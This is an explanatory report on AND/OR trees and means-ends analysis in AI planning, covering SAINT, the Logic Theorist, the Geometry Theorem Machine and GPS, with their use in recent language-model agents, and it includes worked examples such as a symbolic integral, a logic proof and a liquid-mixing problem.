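# AND/OR Trees for Hierarchical Planning in AI Agents, and Their Relation to Means-Ends Analysis

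## What an AND/OR tree represents

An AND/OR tree is a diagram of the ways to reach a goal, or the corresponding data structure in a computer program. The goal is at the top, with smaller goals below it. Some of these are alternatives, so reaching one is enough. Others are parts of a single plan, which works only if all of them are reached.

Programs have searched AND/OR trees since the early 1960s, when SAINT used one to solve integrals. In means-ends analysis, which is a few years older, a problem solver compares the current state with the goal, picks an action that reduces the difference, and takes whatever that action requires as its next goals. The two ideas overlap a good deal, and both have reappeared in work on language-model agents.

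A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a record of events so far, carries out the action the model picks (a click, a search, a command), adds the result to the record and repeats. The record soon grows too long to show which parts of the task are unfinished and which alternatives are untried, so the agent might also keep an AND/OR tree. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem first among its reasons for building a tree into an agent that browses the web.

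Lobo and colleagues also trace hierarchical planning, the breaking of goals into nested subgoals, back to means-ends analysis. They argue that this kind of planning is particularly well suited to open-ended web tasks, where outcomes are uncertain and there are very many possible states and actions. These claims are hard to judge without knowing what an AND/OR tree can express.

### A plan as a path and a plan as a tree

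*A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1970) sorts the methods of the time under three headings. Two of these are the state-space approach and the problem-reduction approach, in which plans have different structures.

Suppose a traveller is at home in the morning and wants to be in Lyon by noon. In state-space search, each node is a whole situation and each link is an action. The first node is "at home, no ticket". Buying a ticket by phone leads to "at home, with a ticket", walking leads to "at the station, with a ticket", and riding the train leads to "in Lyon". The plan is the path through these situations. If the traveller walks first and buys the ticket from a machine at the station, the path is different because it passes through "at the station, no ticket", even though the traveller does much the same things.

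Problem reduction works on the goal instead. It replaces the goal with a set of simpler problems whose solutions together solve it. It then reduces each of those in the same way until it reaches primitive subproblems, which the University of Texas at Austin's *Problem Reduction Representations* describes as immediately solvable. For example, having a ticket is one subproblem and being at the station is another. Because the plan now branches, a single path can no longer represent it. Stein, Lettmann and Hagen (2021) note in *Basic Search Algorithms* that a state-space program can test for success by checking the one situation at the end of its path, while a problem-reduction program has to check a set of endpoints.

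State-space search is a special case of AND/OR search. Kowalski, in *And-or Graphs, Theorem-proving Graphs and Bi-directional Search*, treats path-finding as the case in which every step has at most one premise, and Stein and colleagues describe a state-space graph as an AND/OR graph without AND nodes. Since AND nodes are the only difference, the AND/OR notation adds little for a task that never splits into parts.

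### The Lyon example

A *goal* is a condition to bring about, and a *subgoal* is a goal that somebody pursues because it serves another one. A *decomposition* is one way of reaching a goal, in the form of a set of subgoals that together suffice. The traveller knows two decompositions, one by train and one by car:

- Be in Lyon by noon (OR)
  - Go by train (AND)
    - Have a ticket (OR)
      - Buy a ticket (action)
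    - Be at the station (OR)
      - Walk to the station (action)
    - Ride the train to Lyon (action)
  - Go by car (AND)
    - Have the use of a car (OR)
      - Borrow the neighbour's car (action)
    - Drive to Lyon (action)

An *OR node* is achieved when any one of its children is, and an *AND node* when all of them are. A *leaf action* is something the traveller can do without breaking it down further. In the web agent of Lobo and colleagues, the leaves are operations such as typing a query, clicking a button or going back a page. An action can appear alongside subgoals in a decomposition, as "Ride the train to Lyon" does. Without it the decomposition would not suffice, since the traveller could be at the station with a ticket and never leave.

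An AND node does not by itself specify the order of its children. The traveller may buy the ticket before or after walking to the station, but has to do both before riding the train. A program must therefore store the order separately where it matters. Lobo and colleagues let the children of an AND node be either ordered or unordered. In their example, the task of finding a coffee filter under $50 becomes an AND node with two children, searching for "coffee filter" and applying a price filter.

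A *solution tree* is a complete plan cut out of the larger tree. Start at the root, keep one child at each OR node, keep every child at each AND node, and go on until only leaves remain. The Lyon tree has one real choice, at the root, and so it contains two solution trees. The first is the plan by train:

- Be in Lyon by noon
  - Go by train
    - Have a ticket
      - Buy a ticket
    - Be at the station
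      - Walk to the station
    - Ride the train to Lyon

The second is the plan by car:

- Be in Lyon by noon
  - Go by car
    - Have the use of a car
      - Borrow the neighbour's car
    - Drive to Lyon

The number of solution trees for an OR node is the sum of the numbers for its children, and for an AND node it is the product. If there were three ways to get a ticket and two ways to reach the station, the train branch alone would have 3 × 2 = 6 solution trees, although the AND/OR tree would gain only three leaves. The representation saves work mainly because a program can work on the ticket and the journey to the station separately, without examining each pairing.

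The saving depends on the subproblems being independent, an assumption Stein and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose the town has two stations and the cheap ticket is valid from only one of them. The traveller can solve "Have a ticket" by buying the cheap ticket and "Be at the station" by walking to the wrong station, but the two solutions don't combine into a working plan. If a program can check such a requirement step by step as it moves up the tree, it keeps the saving. Otherwise, Stein and colleagues note, it has to build all the solution trees and test them one at a time, which loses the saving. It usually takes less work to reword the subgoal as "Be at the station from which the ticket is valid".

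### Labels in other texts

This report labels a node by its relation to its children, but some older texts label it by its relation to its parent. In those texts, "Have a ticket" is an AND node because it is one of several things the train plan needs, and "Go by train" is an OR node because it is one of two alternatives. Both labels are the reverse of those in the list above.

Many drawings also leave out the AND nodes and run lines straight from a goal to its subgoals, with a small arc joining the lines that belong together. Stein and colleagues give a mechanical way to convert these drawings, which is to label every node OR and insert a new AND node between the goal and each group of lines joined by an arc. "Go by train" is one of these inserted nodes. It groups three requirements and adds no condition of its own.

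Recent papers also differ in how they label nodes. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for mathematical proofs with a language model. In its graphs, a goal is always an OR node, a decomposition is always an AND node, and the two alternate. Lobo and colleagues are less strict, and let a subgoal be an AND node when the agent sees only one way to split it. The stricter usage makes it easier to add alternatives later. In the Lyon tree, "Have a ticket" is an OR node with a single child, so a second way of getting a ticket can be added as another child.

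### How success and failure pass upward

Stein and colleagues use two labels, "solved" and "unsolvable", and work from the leaves to the root:

- A leaf counts as solved if nothing remains to do there, and as unsolvable if it is a dead end.
- An OR node counts as solved once one child does, and as unsolvable once all its children do.
- An AND node counts as solved once all its children do, and as unsolvable once one child does.

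If the neighbour needs her car today, "Borrow the neighbour's car" is unsolvable, and so is "Have the use of a car", which has no other child. "Go by car" requires the use of a car, so it is unsolvable too, whatever the roads are like. The root is still open because "Go by train" may be solvable. If the traveller can get a ticket, reach the station and board the train, "Go by train" is solved, and so is the root.

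A "solved" label at the root shows only that a plan exists. To recover the plan, the program must pass the solved subtrees up the tree along with the labels.

For an agent that acts while it plans, a solved leaf is an action that has worked. Lobo and colleagues trace an agent's search for a vegan chocolate brownie recipe rated at least four on a recipe site. The root is an AND node with three ordered children: search, select a recipe, and note the recipe. The middle child is an OR node with two candidate recipes. The first meets the requirements, so the agent never opens the second. If neither had met them, the agent would have dropped the note-taking step as pointless and passed the failure up to the root, where it could have tried to revise the plan.

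That last possibility exposes a weakness in the rule for OR nodes. An OR node whose children have all failed is unsolvable only if those children were all the possible alternatives. They may be in a textbook problem with a fixed list of rules. But when a language model proposes the children, they are a sample from what Jain and colleagues call "an effectively unbounded set", and the next proposal might work. Marking a node solved is safer, because a new alternative cannot undo one that has already worked.

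If the decomposition at an AND node leaves something out, all the node's children can succeed while its goal remains unmet. Jain and colleagues rule this out by submitting every decomposition to Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically. A web agent has no such checker, so Lobo and colleagues use the language model to judge, after an AND node's children have succeeded, whether the node's objective has been met.

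### The same tree as a set of rules

An AND/OR tree also has a written form, as rules that put the conclusion first:

- P if Q and R
- P if S

Each rule is one AND node, and all the rules with the same conclusion are the children of one OR node. The top of the Lyon tree comes out as follows:

- in Lyon by noon *if* have a ticket *and* at the station *and* ride the train
- in Lyon by noon *if* have the use of a car *and* drive to Lyon

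To grow the tree, a program takes the goal, finds every rule with that goal as its conclusion, and turns each rule's conditions into new goals. It stops at facts, which are rules with no conditions. For example, if the traveller already has a ticket, "have a ticket" needs nothing further. Kowalski showed that the same rules support search in the opposite direction, from the facts forward to the goal, over the same space of possibilities.

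Rules of this form miss some conclusions that logically follow from them. *A Hole in Goal Trees* (Loveland and Stickel, 1976) gives the example of a swimming pool owner who will get wet whether or not it rains, because she will go swimming if it doesn't. A goal tree for "get wet" cannot establish this conclusion, because one branch ends in "it rains" and another in "it does not rain", and neither is a known fact.

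Loveland and Stickel fix this gap with two additions. The program also stores the contrapositive of each rule, so "if it rains, she gets wet" yields "if she does not get wet, it does not rain". It also treats a branch as proved when the branch reaches the negation of a goal higher up on it. The branch from "it does not rain" now leads to "she does not get wet", which negates the root goal, so the proof succeeds by contradiction. For statements without variables, the method needs no other additions.

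A plain AND/OR tree requires a single branch that works in every case. It cannot combine two branches that each cover half of the cases, which is a limitation in planning as well as in logic. Planners for uncertain outcomes handle this with AND nodes whose children are the possible results of an action.

### When a tree becomes a graph

Suppose the neighbour's car is unavailable but a firm hires out cars from a desk inside the station. "Have the use of a car" then decomposes into "be at the station" and "sign for a car". "Be at the station" is now a subgoal of both the train plan and the car hire, so it has to appear twice in a tree. If the program stores it once and links it to both parents, the result is an *AND/OR graph*. Kowalski draws one problem both ways, and several goals that recur in the tree appear only once each in the graph.

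Sharing saves work because the program need not solve the same subgoal again. But to detect repeats, the program must keep everything it has generated in memory and compare each new subgoal with it. Stein and colleagues think the extra computation and memory are often not worth it. For a search that follows one branch at a time, they judge it better in most cases to solve a few subgoals twice.

Repeats along a single branch are more dangerous. The traveller could get the use of a car by fetching one from a friend's house. That requires being at the friend's house, and she might get there by driving, which requires the use of a car. A program that follows this chain will never stop. Checking for such repeats takes little computation, because the program has to compare a new goal only with the goals directly above it. The Geometry Theorem Machine, an early program for proving theorems in plane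 geometry, discarded any goal that had itself as an ancestor, because if the goal could be proved at all, it could be proved from the higher position. Loveland and Stickel illustrate this with the proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One set of three subgoals is discarded because one of them is the theorem itself, even though the other two are already given.

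## How the first programs used goal trees

The Geometry Theorem Machine was one of a few early programs that worked backward from a goal. SAINT, the Symbolic Automatic INTegrator, is the easiest of them to follow from start to finish. James Slagle wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a doctorate in mathematics, with Marvin Minsky as his adviser. His thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961), describes the program, and a journal article with the same title followed in 1963.

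Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative, or rate of change, is the original function. For example, x³/3 is an integral of x² because its derivative is x². A student can differentiate by following fixed rules, but integrating often means choosing among several tricks without knowing which will work. These tricks are alternatives, so they belong under an OR node. Some integrals also split into a sum of smaller ones. The student has to solve all of these, so they belong under an AND node.

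### The SAINT procedure

SAINT keeps a tree of goals, each of which is an integral to find, and a list of the goals that still need work. It proceeds as follows:

1. Try for an immediate solution by checking whether the integrand (the function to integrate) matches a standard form with a known answer.
2. If it doesn't, apply any transformation that is almost always appropriate, such as moving a constant factor outside the integral or splitting a sum into its terms. Then return to step 1 with the result.
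3. Put whatever remains unsolved on the list, in order of estimated difficulty.
4. Take the easiest goal from the list and apply the risky transformations that fit it, such as a change of variable. Each result is a new goal, which goes through steps 1 to 3.
5. Whenever a goal is solved, pass the success up the tree and prune the goals that no longer matter. Stop if the original integral is solved, and otherwise go back to step 4.

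The difference between steps 2 and 4 keeps the tree small. In *Lecture 2*, an MIT lecture that uses SAINT to teach goal trees, Winston calls the two kinds of transformation "safe" and "heuristic". A safe transformation replaces the goal, since there is little reason to keep the old version as an alternative. A heuristic one may make the integral harder, so SAINT keeps the other options available.

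SAINT estimates the difficulty of an integral by the depth of its integrand, which is the number of operations nested inside one another. For example, x has depth zero, x² has depth one, and sin(x²) has depth two. Multiplying sin(x²) by x adds another level, for a depth of three. This heuristic is a quick guess at the work ahead, and it ignores whether SAINT has a rule that fits the integral.

SAINT prunes its goal tree using the rules for "solved" and "unsolvable" nodes. Once it solves one of several alternative integrals, it can drop the others and everything below them.

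### A worked integral

Slagle's example is the integral

∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx

It matches no standard form, and no safe transformation applies. SAINT therefore tries a change of variable, y = arcsin x, which is the same as putting x = sin y. Then 1 − x² becomes cos²y, the denominator becomes cos⁵y, and dx becomes cos y dy. One cosine cancels, which leaves

∫ sin⁴y/cos⁴y dy

This integral isn't a standard form either, but now SAINT has three ways to go on:

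- Write sin y/cos y as tan y, which gives ∫ tan⁴y dy.
- Write it as 1/cot y, which gives ∫ cot⁻⁴y dy.
- Substitute u = tan(y/2), which gives ∫ 32u⁴/((1 + u²)(1 − u²)⁴) du.

These are alternatives, since an answer to any one of them can be converted into an answer to the integral above it. The first two integrands have depth two and the third is much deeper. SAINT takes the tangent version and substitutes z = tan y. Since dy is then dz/(1 + z²), the new goal is

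∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz

Dividing the numerator by the denominator turns the integrand into z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²). SAINT then splits the sum into three integrals, and this split is the AND node in the example. Two of the integrals are standard forms, with answers z³/3 and −z. Only ∫ 1/(1 + z²) dz remains, and one more substitution would solve it.

Before making that substitution, SAINT returns to an earlier goal still on its list, cot⁻⁴y, because it estimates difficulty by depth and tries the shallowest goal first. The integrand cot⁻⁴y has depth two, whereas 1/(1 + z²) has depth three (a square, an addition and a division). SAINT substitutes v = cot y and gets −∫ 1/(v⁴(1 + v²)) dv, which is deeper than either. Now 1/(1 + z²) is the shallowest goal on the list, so SAINT substitutes w = arctan z. The integral becomes ∫ 1 dw, and the answer is w.

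The whole tree looks like this, with the integrals that SAINT didn't need marked "unused":

- ∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx (OR)
  - ∫ sin⁴y/cos⁴y dy, where y = arcsin x (OR)
    - ∫ tan⁴y dy (OR)
      - ∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz, where z = tan y (OR)
        - Split into a sum (AND)
          - ∫ z² dz (standard form)
          - ∫ −1 dz (standard form)
          - ∫ 1/(1 + z²) dz (OR)
            - ∫ 1 dw, where w = arctan z (standard form)
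    - ∫ cot⁻⁴y dy (OR, unused)
      - −∫ 1/(v⁴(1 + v²)) dv, where v = cot y (unused)
    - ∫ 32u⁴/((1 + u²)(1 − u²)⁴) du, where u = tan(y/2) (unused)

A change of variable replaces one integral with a single new one, so the list omits the one-child AND nodes that would be needed if OR and AND nodes strictly alternated.

To get the answer, SAINT has to work back up the solution tree. At the AND node it adds the three results, which gives z³/3 − z + arctan z. At each change of variable it puts the old variable back. Replacing z with tan y gives (tan³y)/3 − tan y + y, and replacing y with arcsin x gives

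x³/(3(1 − x²)^(3/2)) − x/√(1 − x²) + arcsin x

plus an arbitrary constant. As a check, when x is close to zero the original integrand is close to x⁴, and this expression is close to x⁵/5, the integral of x⁴.

The detour through the cotangent was short, but it shows a flaw in ranking goals one at a time. Two of the three terms in the tangent branch already had answers, so only one integral remained. The depth of 1/(1 + z²) doesn't reflect that. Later algorithms such as AO* avoid this problem by estimating the total work each partial plan requires.

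### How well SAINT did

Slagle tested SAINT on an IBM 7090, a large computer of the time. It solved 52 of the 54 problems he took from MIT's final examinations in freshman calculus, taking an average of two minutes each. The problems are a fair test because nobody wrote them with SAINT's rules in mind. Slagle rated SAINT at roughly the level of a good college freshman, and concluded that a commercially available computer could already solve such problems far faster and more cheaply than a person.

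These results are good evidence that SAINT had suitable rules for freshman calculus, but much weaker evidence of how useful its search was. If a problem needs only standard forms and safe transformations, SAINT never has to choose between branches, so solving it doesn't test how SAINT orders its list.

A direct test of the ordering would compare SAINT with a variant that ignores depth and takes goals in the order it generated them. In the worked integral, the cotangent integral and the one in u were already on the list when 1/(1 + z²) joined it. The variant would have tried both before 1/(1 + z²), while SAINT tried only one.

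Such a comparison would need many problems on which the two versions differed. If they differed on only four, and the orderings were equally good, so that each version had an even chance of doing better on each problem, one of them would still do better on all four about one time in eight. Such a result would therefore be weak evidence that one ordering was better, and it would apply only to integrals of the kind found in freshman examinations.

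Much of SAINT's success depended on recognising which rule fitted an integral, and Slagle's first conclusion was that pattern recognition is fundamentally important. SIN, a later program that Moses describes in *Symbolic Integration*, supports this conclusion. It has several more methods than SAINT and solves integrals nearly as difficult as those in the larger published tables. A program with a better rule for an integral may not need to search at all, however it orders its list.

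### The Logic Theorist and the geometry program

SAINT's organisation came from the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Newell and Simon (1956) described its design in *The Logic Theory Machine*. They contrasted the program with the systematic algorithms then usual in computing because it relied heavily on heuristic methods like those they had observed in people.

The Logic Theorist starts from the formula it has to prove. It first checks whether the formula follows from an axiom or an earlier theorem by substitution, as SAINT checks its standard forms. If not, it works backward. To prove B, it might find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and take A as its new goal. To prove "A implies C", it might find the theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". It checks each new goal for a proof by substitution and puts those it can't prove this way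 on a list for later.

Each of these steps leaves only one thing to prove, because the other premise is already a theorem. The Logic Theorist's tree therefore contains alternatives but no real AND nodes. By Kowalski's account of path-finding, the program is searching for a path, even though it works backward from the theorem to be proved and its nodes are goals.

Herbert Gelernter's program for plane geometry, the Geometry Theorem Machine, needed AND nodes. To prove that two line segments are equal, it might try to show that they are matching sides of congruent triangles. To prove the triangles congruent, it might need three facts, for example that two pairs of sides are equal and that the angles between them are equal.

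Gelernter's program also pruned its tree by checking subgoals against a diagram of the theorem and discarding any that were false in it. Everything the theorem assumes holds in the diagram, so anything that follows from those assumptions must hold there too. For example, if two segments clearly differ in length in the diagram, the program doesn't need to try to prove them equal. Because an AND node fails when any of its children fails, one false subgoal is enough to reject a whole decomposition. The diagram can't prove that a subgoal is true, however, because two segments may happen to be equal in one particular drawing.

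The geometry program could rule out some goals as false, but SAINT could only estimate which goals were easier. The cotangent integral in Slagle's example is a valid but less convenient route to the same answer, so a program cannot reject it as false.

| | Logic Theorist | Geometry program | SAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prove a formula | Prove a fact about a figure | Find an integral |
| Alternatives (OR) | Different theorems to work back from | Different ways to prove the fact | Different risky transformations |
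| Parts (AND) | None, since each step leaves one goal | Several facts needed together | Terms of a sum |
| Where a branch ends | Axioms and earlier theorems | Axioms, earlier theorems and given facts | Standard forms |

All three programs had to limit the number of branches they searched. Minsky later described the central idea of the years before 1962 as "finding heuristic devices to control the breadth of a trial-and-error search" (quoted in Nilsson, 2010, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*). SAINT's use of depth and the geometry program's use of a diagram were both such devices, each built for a single subject.

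### How problem reduction became a named method

Researchers took most of the 1960s to separate what these programs had in common from the knowledge of logic, geometry or calculus built into them. Saul Amarel made an early attempt and spoke on the subject at a conference in September 1965. *An Approach to Heuristic Problem Solving and Theorem Proving* (Amarel, 1967) treated the propositional calculus, the branch of logic in which the Logic Theorist had worked, as a case of problem solving in general.

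Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* argued that researchers would have to understand how a problem's formulation affects the work of solving it before they could design programs that choose a good formulation. SAINT's integral shows this effect on a small scale. ∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx and ∫ tan⁴y dy are the same problem, but the second is only a few routine steps from an answer. SAINT could make such changes only where Slagle had given it a rule for them.

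By 1967 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute were drafting a general account. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the project, groups the Logic Theorist, SAINT, geometry theorem proving and the General Problem Solver as programs in which search plays a major role. It separates the question of how to represent a problem as a search problem from the question of how to search efficiently. SAINT's transformations belong to the first question and its ordered list to the second.

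Nilsson's 1970 survey gave problem reduction its own heading, next to the state-space approach. Nilsson (1971) then put the method into a textbook, *Problem-solving methods in artificial intelligence*. SAINT fits the general form of the method, with its transformations as the reduction rules and its standard forms as the primitive subproblems. A search procedure written for the general form can work on a geometry proof or an integral without change, as long as someone supplies the rules.

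AND/OR graphs soon became standard material. *Applications-oriented AI Research* (Bennett, Buchanan and colleagues, 1979) reproduces the outline of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists search methods for AND/OR graphs alongside those for state spaces and game trees.

In the general form, the reduction rules are given. Slagle supplied SAINT's rules by hand, and many were methods that calculus students already used. The General Problem Solver instead generated subgoals by comparing the current state with the goal.

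## How means-ends analysis finds subgoals

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957, soon after the Logic Theorist. Newell and Simon (1958) gave an early account of it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. They wanted one program that could work on many subjects, so they separated its general procedure, means-ends analysis, from its knowledge of any particular subject.

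In the journey to Lyon, the traveller is at home and wants to be in Lyon, so the difference is a long distance. Riding a train reduces it. "Ride the train" is an *operator*, a type of action with preconditions and effects. A *precondition* must be true before the traveller can use the operator. Here, she must have a ticket and be at the station. Neither is true yet, so each becomes a subgoal, which she treats in the same way as the journey. The station is only a short distance from home, so she can walk there.

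Means-ends analysis finds the subgoal of being at the station by comparing the traveller's situation with the conditions for taking the train. Nobody has to write down in advance that going to Lyon involves this step.

### Three kinds of goal

GPS works on *objects*, which are whatever the task is about. In logic an object is a formula, and in a river-crossing puzzle it is an arrangement of people on the two banks. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes one version of the program in detail. It has three types of goal, each with its own method:

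- **Transform object A into object B.** Compare the two. If they are identical, the goal is solved. If not, set up a goal to reduce a difference between them. When that produces a changed object A′, set up a goal to transform A′ into B.
- **Reduce a difference between A and B.** Find an operator that affects this kind of difference, and set up a goal to apply it to A.
- **Apply an operator to A.** Compare A with the form the operator requires. If A fits, produce the new object. If it doesn't, set up a goal to reduce the difference between A and the required form, and then try the operator again on the changed object.

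The methods call one another. A transform goal leads to a reduce goal, which leads to an apply goal. If an unmet precondition blocks the apply goal, it leads to another reduce goal. Means-ends analysis therefore handles an unmet precondition the same way as the original problem, at any depth in the tree.

Some differences are too trivial to need a goal. If a formula contains a double negation, GPS removes it immediately. If the operator's form has a variable where the object has an expression, GPS substitutes the expression for the variable. Newell calls the operators that do this "immediate".

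### Choosing an operator and rejecting a goal

GPS finds operators with a *table of connections*, which lists the relevant operators for each type of difference. The part of the logic table needed for the example below looks like this:

| Difference | Operator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in a different position | R1 | Turns "A and B" into "B and A", or "A or B" into "B or A" |
| Different connective | R5 | Exchanges "A or B" and "not (not-A and not-B)" |
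| Different connective | R6 | Exchanges "A implies B" and "not-A or B" |

GPS-2-2 skips an operator in the table if it has already tried that operator for the same goal, or if a quick feasibility test shows that the operator is unlikely to fit. In logic, this test compares main connectives. If the formula's main connective is "and", for example, the test rejects the "or" version of R1 and accepts the "and" version.

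The programmer also ranks the differences by difficulty, and may give several the same rank. GPS uses this ranking to compare each new reduce goal with an earlier one, and rejects the new goal if its difference is no easier than the earlier goal's. GPS doesn't test transform and apply goals this way, because they don't specify a difference.

The program applies the test because a subgoal should be a step toward something simpler. Without it, a program with the goal of changing a connective might choose an operator that requires a different connective, set up a new goal to change the connective, and loop. But the ranking is only a guide, and it can reject a subgoal that the solution needs.

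Other checks catch repetition. GPS-2-2 compares every new goal with all the goals it has already created, and every new formula with those it has derived from the same source. It also stops if the goals become nested too deeply or if the run takes too long. Limited memory was one practical reason for so much pruning. Each goal took 100 to 150 words of storage, and the program had at most 16,000 words of working space, so GPS could hold little more than a hundred goals before it had to move some to auxiliary storage.

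### A proof, goal by goal

Newell and Simon published a trace of GPS at work on a small logic problem in 1972, and *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces it. The starting formula, L1, is

R and (not-P implies Q)

and the target, L0, is

(Q or P) and R

In the trace below, indentation shows which goal each subgoal serves, and an arrow marks a new formula.

- Goal 1 (transform): turn L1 into L0
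  - Goal 2 (reduce): remove the difference in position between the two formulas
    - Goal 3 (apply): use R1 on L1
      - Goal 4 (transform): fit L1 to the form R1 requires → L2: (not-P implies Q) and R
  - Goal 5 (transform): turn L2 into L0
    - Goal 6 (reduce): remove the difference in connective between the left sides of L2 and L0
      - Goal 7 (apply): use R5 on the left side of L2
        - Goal 8 (transform): fit that side to the form R5 requires
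          - Goal 9 (reduce): remove the difference between them (rejected, no easier than Goal 6)
      - Goal 10 (apply): use R6 on the left side of L2
        - Goal 11 (transform): fit that side to the form R6 requires → L3: (P or Q) and R
    - Goal 12 (transform): turn L3 into L0
      - Goal 13 (reduce): remove the difference in position between the left sides of L3 and L0
        - Goal 14 (apply): use R1 on the left side of L3
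          - Goal 15 (transform): fit that side to the form R1 requires → L4: (Q or P) and R
      - Goal 16 (transform): turn L4 into L0 (identical, so solved)

GPS compares whole formulas before their parts. L1 and L0 have the same main connective, "and", and the same three letters, but R is on the left in L1 and on the right in L0. GPS therefore swaps the two sides first. The left sides correspond only after this swap, and GPS then finds the next difference, which is that one is an "implies" and the other an "or".

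The table lists R5 for this difference. R5 converts between "or" and "and", so it can't work directly on an "implies". GPS would first have to change the connective, which is the change R5 was meant to make. Making that change is Goal 9, and the ranking test rejects it. GPS goes back to Goal 6 and takes the next operator, R6, which turns "not-P implies Q" into "not-not-P or Q", or simply "P or Q". One more swap completes the proof.

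In Newell's guide, GPS-2-2 solves the same problem in ten goals instead of sixteen, with no rejections. Four of the missing goals (4, 8, 11 and 15) compare a formula with an operator's required form, which GPS-2-2 does as part of the apply method. The other two, Goals 7 and 9, are the detour through R5. The feasibility test can prevent this detour because R5 doesn't have the right connective, so the ranking test doesn't have to cut it off later. Both runs reach the same proof by the same three rewrites.

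### What GPS solved and what people supplied

GPS-2-2 had two finished subjects, symbolic logic and the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, a book that grew out of a 1966 thesis, took a later version much further. They ran it on eleven kinds of task:

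- missionaries and cannibals, and a similar crossing by a father and his sons
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a monkey that has to reach some bananas
- measuring out water with jugs
- a puzzle with three coins
- the bridges of Königsberg, which has no solution
- symbolic integration
- theorems of the predicate calculus
- parsing sentences
- continuing a series of letters

This is a wide range for one procedure, and it is good evidence that means-ends analysis isn't limited to logic. But in all of these tasks, the rules are fixed, a person can state them completely, and the program can recognise a solution.

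The range also depended on a good deal of work by hand. For each subject the programmer had to supply:

- a format for the objects, with routines to read and print them
- the operators and their preconditions
- the types of difference, and a routine to detect them
- the table of connections
- the ranking of the differences
- any filters for ruling out operators

The general part of GPS-2-2 took up about 4,700 words of storage. The logic part, which covered one narrow branch of logic, took up about 2,100, nearly half as much.

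Newell worked out what it would take to add trigonometric identities, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, to GPS. Most of the rules were easy to write down, and a programmer could start with the filter and the difference-detection routine used for logic. Arithmetic was harder. GPS had to simplify x + x to 2x and x/x to 1, and the operator for such simplifications had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. GPS also required operators to have a fixed number of parts, so it could expand A × (B + C) but not a product with a sum of arbitrary length.

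Newell had chosen trigonometry because it was so similar to logic, and he expected chess or an unfamiliar puzzle to be much harder to fit to GPS. He thought adding any new subject still required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works".

Much of the intelligence in a run of GPS is therefore in the table and the ranking. In the logic trace, a person had already entered the fact that R6 is useful for changing an "implies". The procedure detected when that knowledge applied and set up the subgoals needed to use it.

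### GPS as a theory of human problem solving

Newell, Shaw and Simon meant their programs to explain how people think as well as to solve problems. Their 1958 paper, *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, states that a theory of problem solving should predict how well someone will do on a given task and explain which processes produce the result. A program that finds the right proof by a method no person uses would fail the second requirement.

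By 1970, Simon and Newell had a more general account. According to *Human Problem Solving*, a few features of the mind shape how everyone approaches a difficult problem. People carry out essentially one mental process at a time. Their short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and they need five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. They represent the task as a *problem space*, which is roughly the set of situations they can imagine and the moves between them, and they search this space for a solution.

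Nobody with such limits can search widely. Simon and Newell argue that people cope by searching selectively, and that the Logic Theorist showed how effective this can be. It found its more difficult proofs with trees of about 50 branches, while the number of possibilities in an exhaustive search would have had hundreds or thousands of digits. Means-ends analysis is selective in the same way, since a person looks only for actions that affect the present difference.

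Showing that a selective method is sufficient doesn't show that people use it. Simon and Newell admit that there was little evidence for the early claim that the Logic Theorist modeled human thought. To get better evidence, researchers asked people to think aloud while solving a problem, then compared the transcript with the program's trace.

The comparisons also turned up differences. People who worked on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with physical pieces often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one just before it, while GPS kept every position. Newell therefore wrote a special top-level routine for the puzzle that let GPS work only from the current position, much as a person does with the pieces in front of them.

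*A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977) provides a stricter test, using four versions of the puzzle with the same structure but different stories. The story did not affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they tried. A model that combined means-ends heuristics, assumptions about memory, and a process for detecting illegal moves could account for both results. This supports means-ends analysis as one component of human problem solving, but it is weaker support for GPS as a whole. GPS stored every goal with enough information to resume it at any time, which a person who can hold seven symbols in memory could do only slowly, if at all.

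### Means-ends analysis as a prompt

GPS needed a table because it had no other way to connect differences with actions. A language model can propose an operator without a table because it was trained on a great deal of text about which actions produce which results. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) tests whether telling a model to follow means-ends analysis improves its plans. The prompt, MEDAKA, consists of written instructions and a worked example, and the test problems, LiquidWorld, are about mixing liquids.

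The only action in LiquidWorld is to pour some volume from one vessel into another. The volume can be any number up to what the vessel holds, so a planner can't list every possible action and choose among them. In one problem there are four vessels:

- Vessel 1 holds 10 litres of liquid B.
- Vessel 2 holds 10 litres of a mixture that is 40% A and 60% C.
- Vessel 3 holds 10 litres of liquid C.
- Vessel 4 is empty.

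The goal is to have 2 litres in vessel 4, made up of 13.43% A (0.2686 litres), 30.52% B (0.6104 litres) and 56.05% C (1.1210 litres).

Means-ends analysis starts from what is missing. Vessel 4 has no A, so the planner proposes to pour some in. This operator can't be applied until its source and amount are known, so finding each becomes a subgoal. Only vessel 2 contains A, at a concentration of 40%, so supplying the required 0.2686 litres of A takes 0.2686 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6715 litres from that vessel. The planner can now commit to the pour and work out the new state, which includes the 0.4029 litres of C that came with the A. Vessel 4 still needs 0.6104 litres of B, which can come straight from vessel 1, and 1.1210 − 0.4029 = 0.7181 litres of C, which can come from vessel 3.

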